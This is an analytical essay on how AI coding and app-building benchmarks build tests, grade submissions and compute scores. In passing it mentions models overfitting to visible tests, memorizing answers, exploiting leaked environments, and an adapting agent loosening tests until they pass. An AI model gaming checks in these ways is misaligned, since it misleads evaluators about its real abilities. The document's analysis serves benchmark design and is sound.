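Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to questioning a product manager, the person who decides what a product should do. A developer might ask what a command should output when a user adds a certain option, and a model can find out by running the command with that option. The comparison works well for some real jobs, such as replacing an old program whose developers have left, where someone would need to investigate the program in much this way.

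It works less well for new software. A client who wants a notes app may never have considered what should happen to deleted notes. The developer has to notice the gap and ask or make a sensible choice. ProgramBench removes this part of the job because the people who wrote the original program already settled such questions. The model has to find their decisions, which can be difficult, rather than make its own.

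A finished program also doesn't include the reasons for its behaviour. Suppose the original notes app always loses a note's creation date when it restores the note. A product manager would probably call this a bug and ask the developer to fix it. ProgramBench counts any behaviour that the original repeats reliably as correct, so a submission that kept the date could fail. Experienced developers spend a lot of time distinguishing what a system does from what its users need, but making an exact copy doesn't require that judgement.

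Many of the questions a client leaves open are ordinary. Mercor notes that an agent editing an established repository can inherit its decisions about time zones, error messages and which values have to be unique. A model starting from an empty folder has to infer them from the specification. For the notes app, it would have to decide when the 30 days begin for a user who travels, and whether two notes may share a title. Running the original would answer both questions, but a customer probably wouldn't mention either in a request.

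*FlowCheck* (2026) gives some idea of how often a generated app differs from what someone had in mind. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app-building service Lovable to make the same four web apps, including a shop with promotional codes and a scheduler for workshop speakers. Each system received the same prompts to build a first version, add a feature, reorganise the code and then change a feature. The researchers compared every stage with expectations written down beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, including at least one for every app and at least one for every system.

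Writing the expectations first is a reasonable way to imitate a client who knows what they want. But the total combines ignored instructions with sensible guesses about things the prompt left open, and the study covered only 12 combinations of app and system. It shows that these failures are easy to produce, but not how many of them a better specification would have prevented.

Georgian says the first ViBench was meant to find out whether the AI built what the human wanted. For commissioned software, this is a better test than whether two programs produce the same output, but it requires deciding in advance what the human wants. ViBench 2.0 specifies this in 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. Its requests are presumably also the same for every model, since the comparison would otherwise be unfair. A real client, by contrast, might try the notes app after the fifth request, dislike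 it, and ask for something nobody had planned. SWE-CoWork scatters its requirements among colleagues, so the model also has to collect them.

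## Testing programs by their output

Nearly everything a command-line program does ends up as text on the screen, a file on disk or an exit code, which is a number the program returns when it finishes (0 normally means success). These results are easy to check automatically, but a benchmark needs hundreds of good tests for each task. Designers can reuse the source project's own tests or record how the reference program behaves.

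### Cutting a feature out of a working project

In FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues remove one feature from a working Python project and ask the model to implement it again. They then check the result with the developers' own unit tests for that feature.

Suppose the source project converts documents into web pages or PDFs. A script collects the project's test files and runs them to confirm that they work. It chooses one file, such as the tests of PDF export, as the *fail-to-pass* tests, which must fail once the feature is gone and pass once the model has rebuilt it. The script also picks five other test files at random as *pass-to-pass* tests, which must pass before and after the model's work. SWE-bench introduced both terms.

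The script then runs all these tests while Python's built-in tracing tool records which functions call which others. From this record it builds a dependency graph, which links each function to the functions it relies on. A language model reads the PDF tests and separates the functions that belong to the feature from those that only help with testing. Starting from the feature's functions, the script follows the links through the graph, keeping every function that also ran during the pass-to-pass tests and removing the rest. In the document converter, it would remove the function that draws a PDF page but keep the one that opens a file, because web export also uses it.

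Before accepting the task, the script checks that the reduced project passes all the pass-to-pass tests and fails the fail-to-pass tests. It then puts the missing code back and checks that all the tests pass, which shows that the task has at least one solution.

This method can recover a feature that developers built in pieces over several years, whereas SWE-bench takes its tasks from single recorded changes. A person writes the installation commands for each project, which takes about three minutes, and the script does the rest. The method produced 3,825 candidate tasks from 24 repositories. Zhou and colleagues kept 200 that require the model to write more than 100 lines and have a fail-to-pass file that dates from after May 2022 and contains at least 10 tests.

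The script can reliably preserve only the features that the five random test files cover. If the converter's printing feature shared a function with PDF export, and none of the five files tested printing, the script would remove that function and break printing. The later check wouldn't reveal the damage because it uses the same five files. This probably happens occasionally in large projects. The model could still complete the task, but it would be working on a project with a second broken feature.

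### What happens when the tests expect an unstated name

Unit tests call functions by name, so FeatureBench has to give the model the name of the function that the PDF tests call, `export_pdf`, and say where to put it.

SWE-bench doesn't test programs by their output alone, and its tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that the company's model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced details of the code that the description had left open. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail before any assertion ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description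 hadn't asked for. For example, one description reports a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

Including a few miscellaneous faults, the reviewers found flaws in 82 problems, or 59.4% of the sample. The sample consisted of unusually hard problems, so the rate across the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Still, those 82 are 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, well above Epoch AI's estimate that 5–10% contain errors. Oddly, Claude Opus 5 left only 15 of the 500 unsolved, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems. Either many of the flaws were less serious than the reviewers thought, or the model had memorized the missing names from the original code. OpenAI found evidence of such memorization in earlier models.

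OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In one broken task, the prompt shows table-of-contents entries starting with one space, but the hidden tests require two. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common complaint from the engineers who reviewed them was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

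OpenAI attributes much of this to the original purpose of the tests. Developers write them to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make them accept other correct solutions.

FeatureBench's signatures should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`, but Zhou and colleagues overstate their method when they say it guarantees that a correct implementation will pass every test. A signature can specify that `export_pdf` returns text without specifying whether the text begins with one space or two. The task also describes the expected behaviour, but when the developers left no notes, a language model writes parts of that description from the code and could easily omit such a small detail.

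### Adapting the tests to the submission

In E2EDevBench, Zeng and colleagues give the model only a requirements document, let it organise the code in any way, and then adapt the tests to fit that code.

After the model submits its project, a separate agent adapts the original tests to the new code. If the original test calls `export_pdf(doc)` but the submission uses `Exporter(doc).save("pdf")`, the agent rewrites the call but should keep the expected result unchanged. Technical restrictions prevent the agent from editing the submission, because it might otherwise fix the bugs the tests are supposed to reveal.

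A language model then receives the test results, the submitted code and the requirements, and marks each requirement as implemented or not implemented. Zeng and colleagues chose this yes-or-no question because earlier research had found it more reliable than asking a model for a quality score. They ask it three times, and a verdict counts only if all three answers agree:

implementation rate = requirements unanimously marked as implemented ÷ all requirements

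If a project has 20 requirements, of which 11 get three positive answers, 6 get three negative answers and 3 get a mixture, its implementation rate is 11/20, or 55%, because requirements with mixed answers count as not implemented. This rate is the benchmark's main measure, and the pass rate on the adapted tests is secondary.

This arrangement leaves the model free to design its own code, as a real developer is, but two language models now help determine the submission's score. The adapting agent might misunderstand unfamiliar code and fail a good submission, or loosen a test until it passes. Asking the judging model for three verdicts reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake it makes every time. The results can probably separate a strong agent from a weak one on the same 50 projects, but a difference of a few points would be hard to interpret.

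### Recording what a working program does

ProgramBench avoids the problem by never inspecting the submission's code. John Yang, its joint first author, told the data company Snorkel AI that the idea came from his colleague Kilian Lieret, who remarked that the finished product matters, not its implementation.

Few source projects have tests that work this way, so Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write most of the tests. They tried three methods. When they gave the agent one instruction to write a comprehensive set, it produced an average of only 27.8 tests per task. Six narrower instructions, covering areas such as help text, configuration files and input and output, raised the average to 51.7. The method they adopted gives the agent a measurable target and makes it keep going, which produced between 200 and 2,000 tests for most tasks. It works like this:

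1. The agent runs the program and reads its source code, documentation and existing tests. If any of those tests run the finished program from outside, the agent adopts them.
2. It writes new tests in Python. Each one runs the program and makes assertions about the text it prints, its exit code or the files it creates.
3. It measures *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines of code that run at least once during the tests. It then writes more tests aimed at the lines that haven't run.
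4. A linter, which is a program that scans code for known bad patterns, flags tests with weak assertions. The agent revises these, along with any tests that the original program fails.
5. The agent repeats the process until the tests reach a target level of coverage.
6. A final check discards every test that the original program doesn't pass consistently, and every test that a dummy program passes. The dummy is a trivially wrong stand-in for the real program.

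The completed benchmark has 248,853 tests. The agent wrote about four-fifths of them and took the rest from the projects' own collections.

The better tests resemble small experiments. One uses zstd, a file compressor, to compress 4,096 random bytes. It confirms that zstd's integrity check accepts the compressed file, changes one byte in the middle, and confirms that the check rejects the altered file. Another has FFmpeg generate a twentieth of a second of silence and then copy the sound file, and requires the two files to be identical.

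### Weak and strong assertions

A test can run a great deal of code and check almost none of it. Take an invented text tool called `dedupe`, which removes repeated lines and keeps the first copy of each. Both tests below give it the same three lines, "red", "blue" and "red":

```python
def test_weak(run):
    result = run("dedupe", stdin="red\nblue\nred\n")
    assert result.returncode == 0
    assert "red" in result.stdout

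def test_strong(run):
    result = run("dedupe", stdin="red\nblue\nred\n")
    assert result.returncode == 0
    assert result.stdout == "red\nblue\n"
```

The weak test requires only that the program finish without an error and print "red" somewhere. The strong test requires exactly two lines, in the right order. The table shows how five faulty versions of `dedupe` would do on each test.

| Fault in the submission | Weak test | Strong test |
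|---|---|---|
| Prints an error and stops | Fails | Fails |
| Prints the input unchanged | Passes | Fails |
| Removes repeats but sorts the lines alphabetically | Passes | Fails |
| Simply deletes the last line | Passes | Passes |
| Treats "Red" and "red" as repeats | Passes | Passes |

ProgramBench's linter has 21 rules for finding weak tests. It flags a test that checks only for a successful exit code, accepts either of two outputs, or catches its own errors and continues. It also flags a test that searches for text shorter than 15 characters, such as "red".

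Rules of this kind are useful but crude. The zstd test checks only exit codes, which the linter's rules class as weak, but it can detect a real fault. A submission could also pass it without compressing anything, just by copying the file and adding a checksum (a number calculated from the contents that no longer matches when the contents change). A single test is rarely conclusive, and the other zstd tests presumably catch a submission that doesn't compress.

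Yang and colleagues measure the effect of the linter and its accompanying checks using the *dummy pass rate*, the share of a task's tests that the dummy program passes despite doing nothing useful. The average rate was 18.5% without these controls and 3.7% with them. The final check then removed the remaining tests that the dummy had passed, which affected 24 tasks.

The controls also lowered the scores of four leading models by 20–30 percentage points on the same tasks, although the models' ranking stayed the same. This supports using the tests to rank models but casts doubt on absolute pass rates. If changing how the assertions are written can move a score by 25 points, a 60% pass rate means little unless the reader knows how strict the tests are.

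Removing tests that a dummy passes also eliminates only the worst tests. The version of `dedupe` that deletes the last line is much closer to a working program than any dummy, and it still passes the strong test. A more demanding approach, called mutation testing, is to plant small faults in the original program and count how many the tests detect.

### How much of the program the tests reach

Yang and colleagues compare the line coverage of their tests with that of the tests the projects' developers wrote.

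| Projects compared | Generated tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 projects, mean | 79.7% | 56.8% |
| 100 projects, median | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| 12 projects with their own behavioural tests, mean | 62.2% | 66.1% |

The generated tests compare favourably across 100 projects, but the comparison is largely with unit tests, and some projects are only lightly tested. The 12-project comparison is tougher and more informative because the projects are all hard tasks, including FFmpeg and PHP, and their developers have built serious behavioural tests over many years. The generated tests match or exceed the developers' coverage in six of the twelve.

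The paper reports an average of 62.2% for those twelve projects, but its figures for the individual projects average 64.5%. The generated tests also fall more than 10 points short of the developers' tests in four projects, not two as the text says. These corrections hardly affect the conclusion that an agent with a budget of $3 per project wrote tests that reach about as much code as the developers' own, which is impressive. But coverage is poor for some projects, such as Doxygen, which generates documentation from source code. The generated tests run only 13% of Doxygen's lines, against 24.8% for the developers' tests, so a submission could lack most of its features and still pass every generated test.

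Coverage also measures only which lines ran, so even high coverage doesn't show that any assertion depended on the results. The weak test for `dedupe`, for example, would run nearly every line of a simple version of the program.

The agent measures test coverage on the original source code, but the submission has different code, which can fail in different places. Suppose the original `dedupe` keeps every distinct line in memory, but a submission saves memory by moving old lines to a temporary file after the first 100,000. The original has no code for that, so tests could cover 100% of it without including an input that long, and they could miss a bug in how the submission uses the temporary file.

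### Matching the whole output

In MirrorCode, Epoch AI gives the submission and the reference program the same input and compares everything they print, including error messages. The outputs must match exactly, so the benchmark doesn't need carefully written assertions. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, whose inputs come from the original project's tests, real-world data and language models.

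Exact matching prevents the failures in the weak column of the `dedupe` table because it always compares the whole text. But it also penalizes an extra space as much as a wrong answer. Penalizing the extra space was unfair in SWE-Bench Pro because the prompt gave the wrong number of spaces and the model had no way to check. In MirrorCode, the model can run the original program and count the spaces, so the strictness mostly just makes the task more tedious.

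MirrorCode also differs from ProgramBench in showing the agent many of its tests, with an average of 34% hidden. The agent can run a tool that scores its code on the visible tests, fix what failed and try again as often as its budget allows. This is closer to how programmers normally work. The agent can also tell from the visible tests which parts of the program matter, so it doesn't have to guess whether an obscure option is worth its time. An agent working on ProgramBench has to write its own tests by comparing its program with the original.

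Visible tests create an incentive to write code that fits the examples and little else. A version of `dedupe` might correctly handle every kind of input in the visible tests but fail on an empty file. Hidden tests can expose this only if they differ enough from the visible ones. If a program had ten tests of nearly the same command and three were hidden, code fitted narrowly to the other seven would probably pass all ten. The share of hidden tests therefore matters less than whether they cover situations that the visible ones don't.

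Epoch AI does the scoring in a separate container that has no copy of the reference program.

### Faults found in the published tests

ProgramBench's process is almost entirely automatic. Vetto, the company behind ProgramBench Vetted, says its audit of the published tasks found recurring faults: duplicated tests, environments that are faulty or leak information, opportunities to cheat, and unfair checks.

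Duplicated tests give some behaviour too much weight in the test pass rate. If 300 of a program's 1,000 tests checked its help text in slightly different ways, a submission that printed the right help text and did nothing else would score 30%. Vetto says that a task shouldn't award most of its score for copying a shallow interface like this. Duplicates don't affect whether a task is resolved, because a submission must pass every test to resolve it. This is another reason to treat ProgramBench's test pass rates with more caution than its main results.

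A leak is anything left in the container that reveals how the original program works, such as a file produced by compiling it. Leaks make tasks too easy and unfair checks make them too hard, so a benchmark with both could produce a plausible average score even though many individual results are wrong.

For Vetto, people choose the source projects, and five models then write tests in up to 15 independent attempts per program. Scripts remove any test that the original program fails, that a dummy program passes, or that gives inconsistent results. A further stage merges tests that check the same behaviour.

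Agents that the company calls judges then inspect the container and the tests, and score what they find. Other agents try to cheat. If a judge finds a fault that seems repairable, a "doctor" agent tries to fix it and returns the task to the same judge. When repeated repairs fail, a human reviewer takes over and can fix the task, give the doctor instructions or reject the task. The reviewers also make the final decision on every task and add recurring faults to the judges' criteria.

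Using several models to write the tests seems the most valuable of these changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built all 200 original tasks, so any kind of input it tends to overlook is probably missing throughout the benchmark. The judges' value is harder to assess, because a judge that shares the test writer's idea of "reasonable" will approve the same unfair tests. The 15 attempts may even make fairness harder to achieve, because more attempts uncover more obscure behaviour. This improves coverage but also produces more tests of things no sensible person would try.

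### Why passing every test is not proof

A single sound test is enough to show that a submission differs from the original. No number of passed tests can show that the two are the same. If R is the reference program, S is the submission and the tests use the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then passing every test establishes that

S(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

whereas equivalence would require S(x) = R(x) for every possible input x. Even `dedupe` accepts any text of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs.

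*From I/O to Code with Discovery Agent* (2026), which studies how models write programs from examples, points out that many programs can fit the same finite set of inputs and outputs. For example, the version of `dedupe` that merely deletes the last line passes the strong test. A second test with the input "red", "red", "blue" would catch that fault, because the correct output is "red", "blue" and the faulty version prints "red" twice. Neither test would catch the fault with capital letters. For any finite set of tests, a programmer could write a program that gives the right answer for exactly those inputs and the wrong answer for all others.

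Nobody would write such a program by accident, so passing many tests is still good evidence. If the test inputs were, ideally, independent random samples from ordinary use, a submission that gave a wrong result with probability p would pass n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Under that assumption, a submission that passed all 770 tests of a typical ProgramBench task would very probably fail on less than roughly 0.4% of ordinary uses.

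The assumption is badly wrong for these benchmarks, though. ProgramBench's agent chooses inputs to reach untested lines of code, so it tests rare options far more often than people use them, and many of its tests resemble one another. A submission might pass all 770 tests and fail on more than 0.4% of a particular user's files, or on none of them. Even a 0.4% failure rate wouldn't always be acceptable, since a company that ran the program 10,000 times a day would get about 40 wrong results daily.

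Yang and colleagues describe their evaluation as a "lower bound" on correctness, meaning that a submission that fails is definitely incorrect, while one that passes may still differ from the original on untested inputs. They also note that the tests don't measure speed or memory use. However, a failure proves a submission incorrect only if the test is sound, and OpenAI's reviewers found dozens of tests that rejected correct code. A ProgramBench test is less likely to do so, since the original program has to pass it repeatedly, but a failure still shows only that the submission behaves differently from the original, and the bug may be in the original.

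It is sometimes possible to prove that a program is correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* presents tasks in which a model writes code together with a proof that the code meets a formal specification, and a computer checks the proof. The paper also notes that ordinary testing can typically reveal bugs but not establish that there are none. Somebody has to write the specification in precise mathematical terms, which is manageable for a function that sorts a list, but nobody has a complete formal specification of FFmpeg. Using the original program as the specification doesn't remove the difficulty, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always produce the same output. This follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s. A proof may still be feasible for a particular pair of small programs.

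A working reference program does have one great practical advantage, which is that evaluators can always add more tests. As Yang and colleagues point out, this is trivial. An evaluator can choose a new input, run the original program and record the result. The evaluator could even wait until the model has submitted its code, look for likely weaknesses in it, and write inputs that target them. For the version of `dedupe` that uses a temporary file, that would mean trying 100,001 lines.

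## Testing apps through their interface

An app, unlike a command-line program, displays its results on a screen, and users reach them by tapping and typing, so a test has to operate the app as well as check it. Evaluators automate this with either a script that repeats fixed steps or an AI agent that reads instructions and decides how to navigate the app.

### Turning a recording into a test

Ran and colleagues make AppForge's scripts by recording the original apps in use. They install an app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and give an AI agent one feature to try, such as restoring a deleted note. The agent starts at the app's main screen and stops once it has used the feature successfully. At each step, a standard Android testing tool called UIAutomator lists every element on the screen, with its text, resource-id, type and position. The agent records what it tapped or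 typed, why it did so and how the screen changed.

In the notes app, one step of the recording might list a "Shopping" label and a button called `btn_bin`. It would also show that the agent tapped `btn_bin` to look for deleted notes, and that a new screen opened.

Ran and colleagues favour this method because it captures the most natural way of using each feature. But an agent pursuing a goal has little reason to do anything wrong, so the recordings probably contain few of the mistakes that an app has to handle, such as trying to restore the same note twice.

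A language model then turns each recording into a Python script, and later writes the task description from the scripts. Each script repeats the recorded actions and ends with an assertion, which can state only that an element is on the screen or that it isn't. Two tests for the notes app might look like this, with simplified commands:

```python
def create_and_delete(phone):
    phone.tap(id="btn_new")
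    phone.type(id="input_title", text="Shopping")
    phone.tap(id="btn_save")
    phone.tap(text="Shopping")
    phone.tap(id="btn_delete")

def test_delete(phone):
    create_and_delete(phone)
    assert not phone.exists(text="Shopping")

def test_restore(phone):
    create_and_delete(phone)
    phone.tap(id="btn_bin")
    phone.tap(id="btn_restore")
    phone.press_back()
    assert phone.exists(text="Shopping")
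```

`test_restore` and `test_delete` are much stronger together than either is alone. `test_restore` would pass if the delete button only returned the user to the main screen and the restore button did nothing, because the note would never have left the list. `test_delete` catches that fault, but it would pass if the app showed a blank screen, which contains no note called "Shopping". `test_restore` would fail in that case because the note would be missing.

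Five Android developers from the team behind the messaging app WeChat review AppForge's tasks, checking the wording of each description and the expected result of each test. Their review should catch most incorrect assertions, but missing assertions are harder to notice.

### Compiling, testing and fuzzing

AppForge evaluates a submission automatically, in four steps:

1. The evaluation software adds the model's files to an empty app template and compiles the result.
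2. If the app compiles, the software installs it on an emulator running Android 12.
3. The test scripts operate the app and record which assertions hold.
4. A *fuzzer*, which is a tool that feeds a program random or unexpected input, tries to make the app crash.

Fuzzing catches some faults that the scripts miss. About half of the apps that passed every test still crashed when fuzzed. Fuzzing doesn't need a recording or an expected result, because a crash is always a fault. But random input is unlikely to get past a login screen, so an app that doesn't crash may still have serious faults on the screens behind it.

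The crash rate and the test pass rate use different denominators. The crash rate is the share of compiled apps that crash. Ran and colleagues define the test pass rate as an average over compiled apps too, but their published figures don't fit that definition. Only 7 of GPT-4.1's 101 first attempts compiled, and one of them passed all its tests, so the average over those seven must be at least 14%. The reported rate is 2.44%, which makes sense only if the 94 apps that failed to compile count as zeros. Including those apps is arguably better, since an app that doesn't compile is useless.

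*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei and two Chinese universities, is a more recent mobile benchmark that also uses scripts. In its 153 tasks, the agent modifies existing apps rather than building them from scratch. The apps run on OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system related to the one on Huawei's phones. People wrote the 242 checks by hand, and at least two people validated each check. All the checks are fail-to-pass tests, so an agent that changes nothing scores zero.

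One task describes a chat screen in four scenarios. Tapping a plus sign should open a tray of options, and long text should make the input box grow. Typing should bring up a "Send" button that adds the message to the chat, and deleting the text should bring back the plus sign. Each scenario has its own check, and all four must pass for the task to count as complete. The task description covers what users see but includes no internal names, so the test scripts presumably find most elements by their visible text. Finding them this way is easier when every submission builds on the same existing app.

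### Graders that use a browser

Tran and colleagues test each Vibe Code Bench app with 6 to 23 *workflows*, short series of actions with expected results. One workflow for a social network is to create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. The benchmark has 964 workflows with 10,131 steps in total. The steps are fixed in advance, so the browser grader decides only how to carry them out.

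In a workflow for the notes app, the grader might create a note called "Shopping" in the "Home" folder, delete it, check that it is gone, restore it and check that it is back in "Home". The instructions wouldn't need to name any buttons.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the apps using a tool that lets it see and control a browser. It opens a new browser session for each workflow and marks each step as a pass or a fail, with a limit of 100 actions. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps pass, and an app's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

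Tran and colleagues chose the 90% threshold to tolerate minor errors, but the rule doesn't distinguish minor errors from major ones. A ten-step workflow can pass even if the one failed step is the check that the restored note came back. The rule is also uneven, since it allows one failed step in a ten-step workflow but none in a nine-step workflow. If the grader runs out of time before giving a verdict, the workflow fails, so an app can lose marks because the grader had difficulty.

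In ViBench 2.0, Catasta counts a build as passing only if it passes all of its product's test plans. *Partial Routing* (2026) describes the test plans in the original ViBench as instructions in ordinary language, and says they match Replit's practical criterion that an app should work when users click around.

In the original ViBench, Zhong and colleagues have the grader control the browser one command at a time. The grader can see the result of each command before writing the next, so unlike a fixed script, it can adapt to a layout that nobody anticipated.

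One app in the original ViBench stores notes behind a password. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes a check in which the tester unlocks the app, edits a note and reloads the page, after which the app should ask for the password again. One of the two builds compared in the paper did so, but the other stayed unlocked and left the notes visible. A grader that skipped the reload would have missed this serious fault.

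Test designers can make grading easier by keeping each test simple. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which web applications grow through successive requests, limits every test to about six clicks or typing actions. The grader never has to invent data, and many tests require an exact value, with the data chosen so that a naive build would show a different one. For example, a test of the notes app might supply twelve notes, three of them in the bin, and require the main screen to show a count of nine. A build that failed to exclude deleted notes would show twelve, and the grader would only have to read the number. Keeping tests this simple means that EvoWeb can't test dragging, sliders, hovering or keyboard navigation, so an app in which these were all broken could still get full marks.

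### Combining fixed checks with a grader

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods for Mercor's 12 clones of business products, such as the appointment scheduler Calendly. The specification leaves the architecture to the model but describes in detail the API, which is the set of requests that other software can send to the app. Each product has between 39 and 187 fixed checks that send these requests without using the screen. A computer-using agent then opens the finished app in a browser and works through a list of weighted criteria, keeping screenshots and a log of its actions as evidence. Each method contributes half of the score.

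The two halves can give very different results. GPT-5.5's clones of HubSpot, which manages a company's customer records, passed about 85% of the fixed checks but only about 14% of the agent's criteria. Much of the underlying logic was correct, but users couldn't reach it through the interface. GPT-5.6 Sol's clones sometimes had the opposite fault: an action seemed to succeed on the screen but changed the stored data incorrectly or not at all. A test that used only one method would have missed one of these faults.

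Across all 12 products, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 78% to 71% on the fixed checks, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 78% to 67% when the agent does the testing. An evaluator using only one method would have found a clear winner, although the combined scores are close, at 73% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fixed checks can also test simultaneous actions, which a single agent with a browser can't. For example, a script can send two bookings for the same appointment at the same time and check that the app accepts only one. An agent clicking through the pages would make one booking after the other, so it might never discover that the app could double-book. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that future tests could use many simulated users at once.

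Before accepting a task, Mercor's experts build a reference solution, which must score 100% on both halves in three grading runs. This helps catch faulty tests, but the experts write the fixed checks against that solution, so a different and equally good design could still fail. A perfect score for a correct app also doesn't show that the agent would notice faults in an incorrect one.

Mutation testing could check for this. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) recommends it for testing apps whose code the tester has never seen. For the notes app, an evaluator could disconnect the restore button and see whether the grader still passed the app.

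### How often browser graders agree with people

Tran and colleagues had three people repeat the grader's work on 18 apps that three models had built from six specifications. For each app, two of the three people carried out the same steps by hand, without knowing which model had built it or how anyone else had scored it. The table shows how often different graders gave the same verdict as a human reviewer across the 1,401 steps.

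| Grader | Agreement with human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 88.6–93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

Three of the models come close to human reviewers. GPT-5.2's agreement is below the 50% that tossing a coin would give, so it is probably making a systematic mistake, such as marking many working steps as failed. GPT-5.2 was among the best models at building the apps, so a model that builds software well does not necessarily grade it well.

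Zhong and colleagues report much higher agreement for the original ViBench's grader, 99% over 1,082 steps, or about 11 disagreements. The comparison with Vibe Code Bench is only rough because the apps and steps differ. Raw agreement also depends on the share of steps that work. If 95% of steps worked, a grader that passed everything would reach 95% agreement without detecting any faults.

Small disagreements about steps can add up to large ones about workflows. If they occurred at random, a grader with 86.4% agreement would match a human reviewer on every step of only 23% of ten-step workflows, while a grader with 99% agreement would do so for 90%. Actual agreement on workflows is probably better, particularly for Vibe Code Bench, because errors tend to cluster and the 90% rule allows for some isolated mistakes. For example, a grader that can't log in will fail every later step too.

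ViBench 2.0 is stricter because a product must pass all of its plans, an average of 32. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of plans at random, a flawless product with 32 plans would pass only about 72% of the time. Catasta says the grading protocol was validated to keep this score reliable.

The results put a rough limit on how often the grader fails a plan that should pass. The best model delivered a fully working product in 65% of builds. If the grader had wrongly failed more than about 1.3% of plans at random, that figure would have been below 65% even if every build were flawless. The error rate could be somewhat higher if the errors were clustered. The calculation doesn't limit how often the grader passes a plan that should fail, which may be the more worrying mistake for a company choosing a model. *Partial Routing* notes that Replit also runs online A/B tests, which compare versions of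 its product with real users, before it changes its agent.

EvoWeb used a less laborious form of validation, a manual inspection of the grader's actions, the visual evidence and the scores in about 200 randomly chosen test runs. This should reveal common failures, but it is weaker evidence than Tran and colleagues' study, because people who can see the grader's verdict may be inclined to accept it.

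### Variation between runs

A browser grader can also give the same app different scores each time it grades it. Tran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same 18 finished apps five times. Separately, they had each of the three models build the six apps five times and graded each new build once. The table shows the standard error of each model's average score, in percentage points.

| Model that built the apps | Same apps, graded again | New builds |
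|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 3.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.16 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Most of the variation comes from the builds. Tran and colleagues estimate that the grader accounts for about 8% of it for the first two models and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The true shares are probably a little higher, because the scores for the new builds also include the grader's variation. But regrading measures only consistency, so GPT-5.2 might misjudge the same steps every time and still look perfectly reliable.

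Scripts should be more repeatable because they always take the same actions, although a slow emulator can still make a script fail. OpenHarmony Bench therefore includes a check only if the task's reference solution passes it in at least two runs. Even so, the leading models' scores varied by 3 to 9 percentage points across three complete runs, presumably because the models wrote different code each time.

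### Choosing between a script and a grader

The table shows how the two methods would probably handle five submissions for the notes app, assuming that the grader's instructions, like `test_restore`, cover deleting the note, restoring it and checking that it is back.

| What the submission does | Sound? | Script | Browser grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Restore this note?" before restoring it | Yes | Fails, because it never answers | Passes |
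| Takes three seconds to update the list | Arguably | Fails unless the script waits | Usually passes |
| Restores the title in white text on a white background | No | Passes | Fails if it relies on what it sees |
| Restores the title but loses the text of the note | No | Passes | Passes unless it opens the note |
| Loses the restored note when the app restarts | No | Passes | Passes |

The last two rows show failures of the test plan more than of either method. Both a script and a grader can open the note or restart the app, but someone has to think of including that step.

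Scripts tend to reject good apps that have unexpected details, such as a different name for a button. Some evidence of how common this is comes from benchmarks for AI agents that use existing websites and desktop programs. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five of these benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The evaluator had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%. Qian describes the scripted checks common in such benchmarks as brittle. The rate could be quite different for app-building benchmarks, and because the audit covered only failures, it doesn't show how many bad results passed.

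A grader's mistakes are harder to predict than a script's. It may click the wrong button and fail a working app, or accept the message "Note restored" without checking that the note is there. A developer can find the line where a script failed, but may have to replay a grader's screenshots to understand its verdict.

Graders leave the model more freedom over the design, but not complete freedom. Vibe Code Bench requires every model to use the same web framework and database system because, according to Tran and colleagues, the apps were otherwise too varied to evaluate consistently at scale. This mostly affects how the evaluators start and run each app, so the model can still arrange the pages in any way.

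The greatest advantage of scripts may be their low cost. They take work to write, but running them again costs almost nothing, whereas a grader has to examine every page for every submission. Grading one workflow cost $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9 cents with GPT-5.2, the grader that did worse than a coin flip. At $1.48 per workflow, grading an average app in Vibe Code Bench's test set would cost about $14, more than the $11.91 it cost to build one with GPT-5.3-Codex, the highest-scoring model.

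## How the score depends on the metric and the budget

Evaluators can turn the same test results into very different scores. Suppose a model attempts four tasks and passes 100%, 99.9%, 96% and 40% of their tests. Evaluators could truthfully report 84% if they average the pass rates, 75% if they count the tasks the model finished or nearly finished, or 25% if they count only the task it finished.

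### Scoring one attempt at each task

For a benchmark with N tasks, let nᵢ be the number of tests for task i and pᵢ the number that the submission passes. Three measures are common:

- mean test pass rate = (p₁/n₁ + p₂/n₂ + … + p_N/n_N) ÷ N
- resolved = number of tasks with pᵢ = nᵢ, divided by N
- almost resolved = number of tasks with pᵢ/nᵢ ≥ 0.95, divided by N

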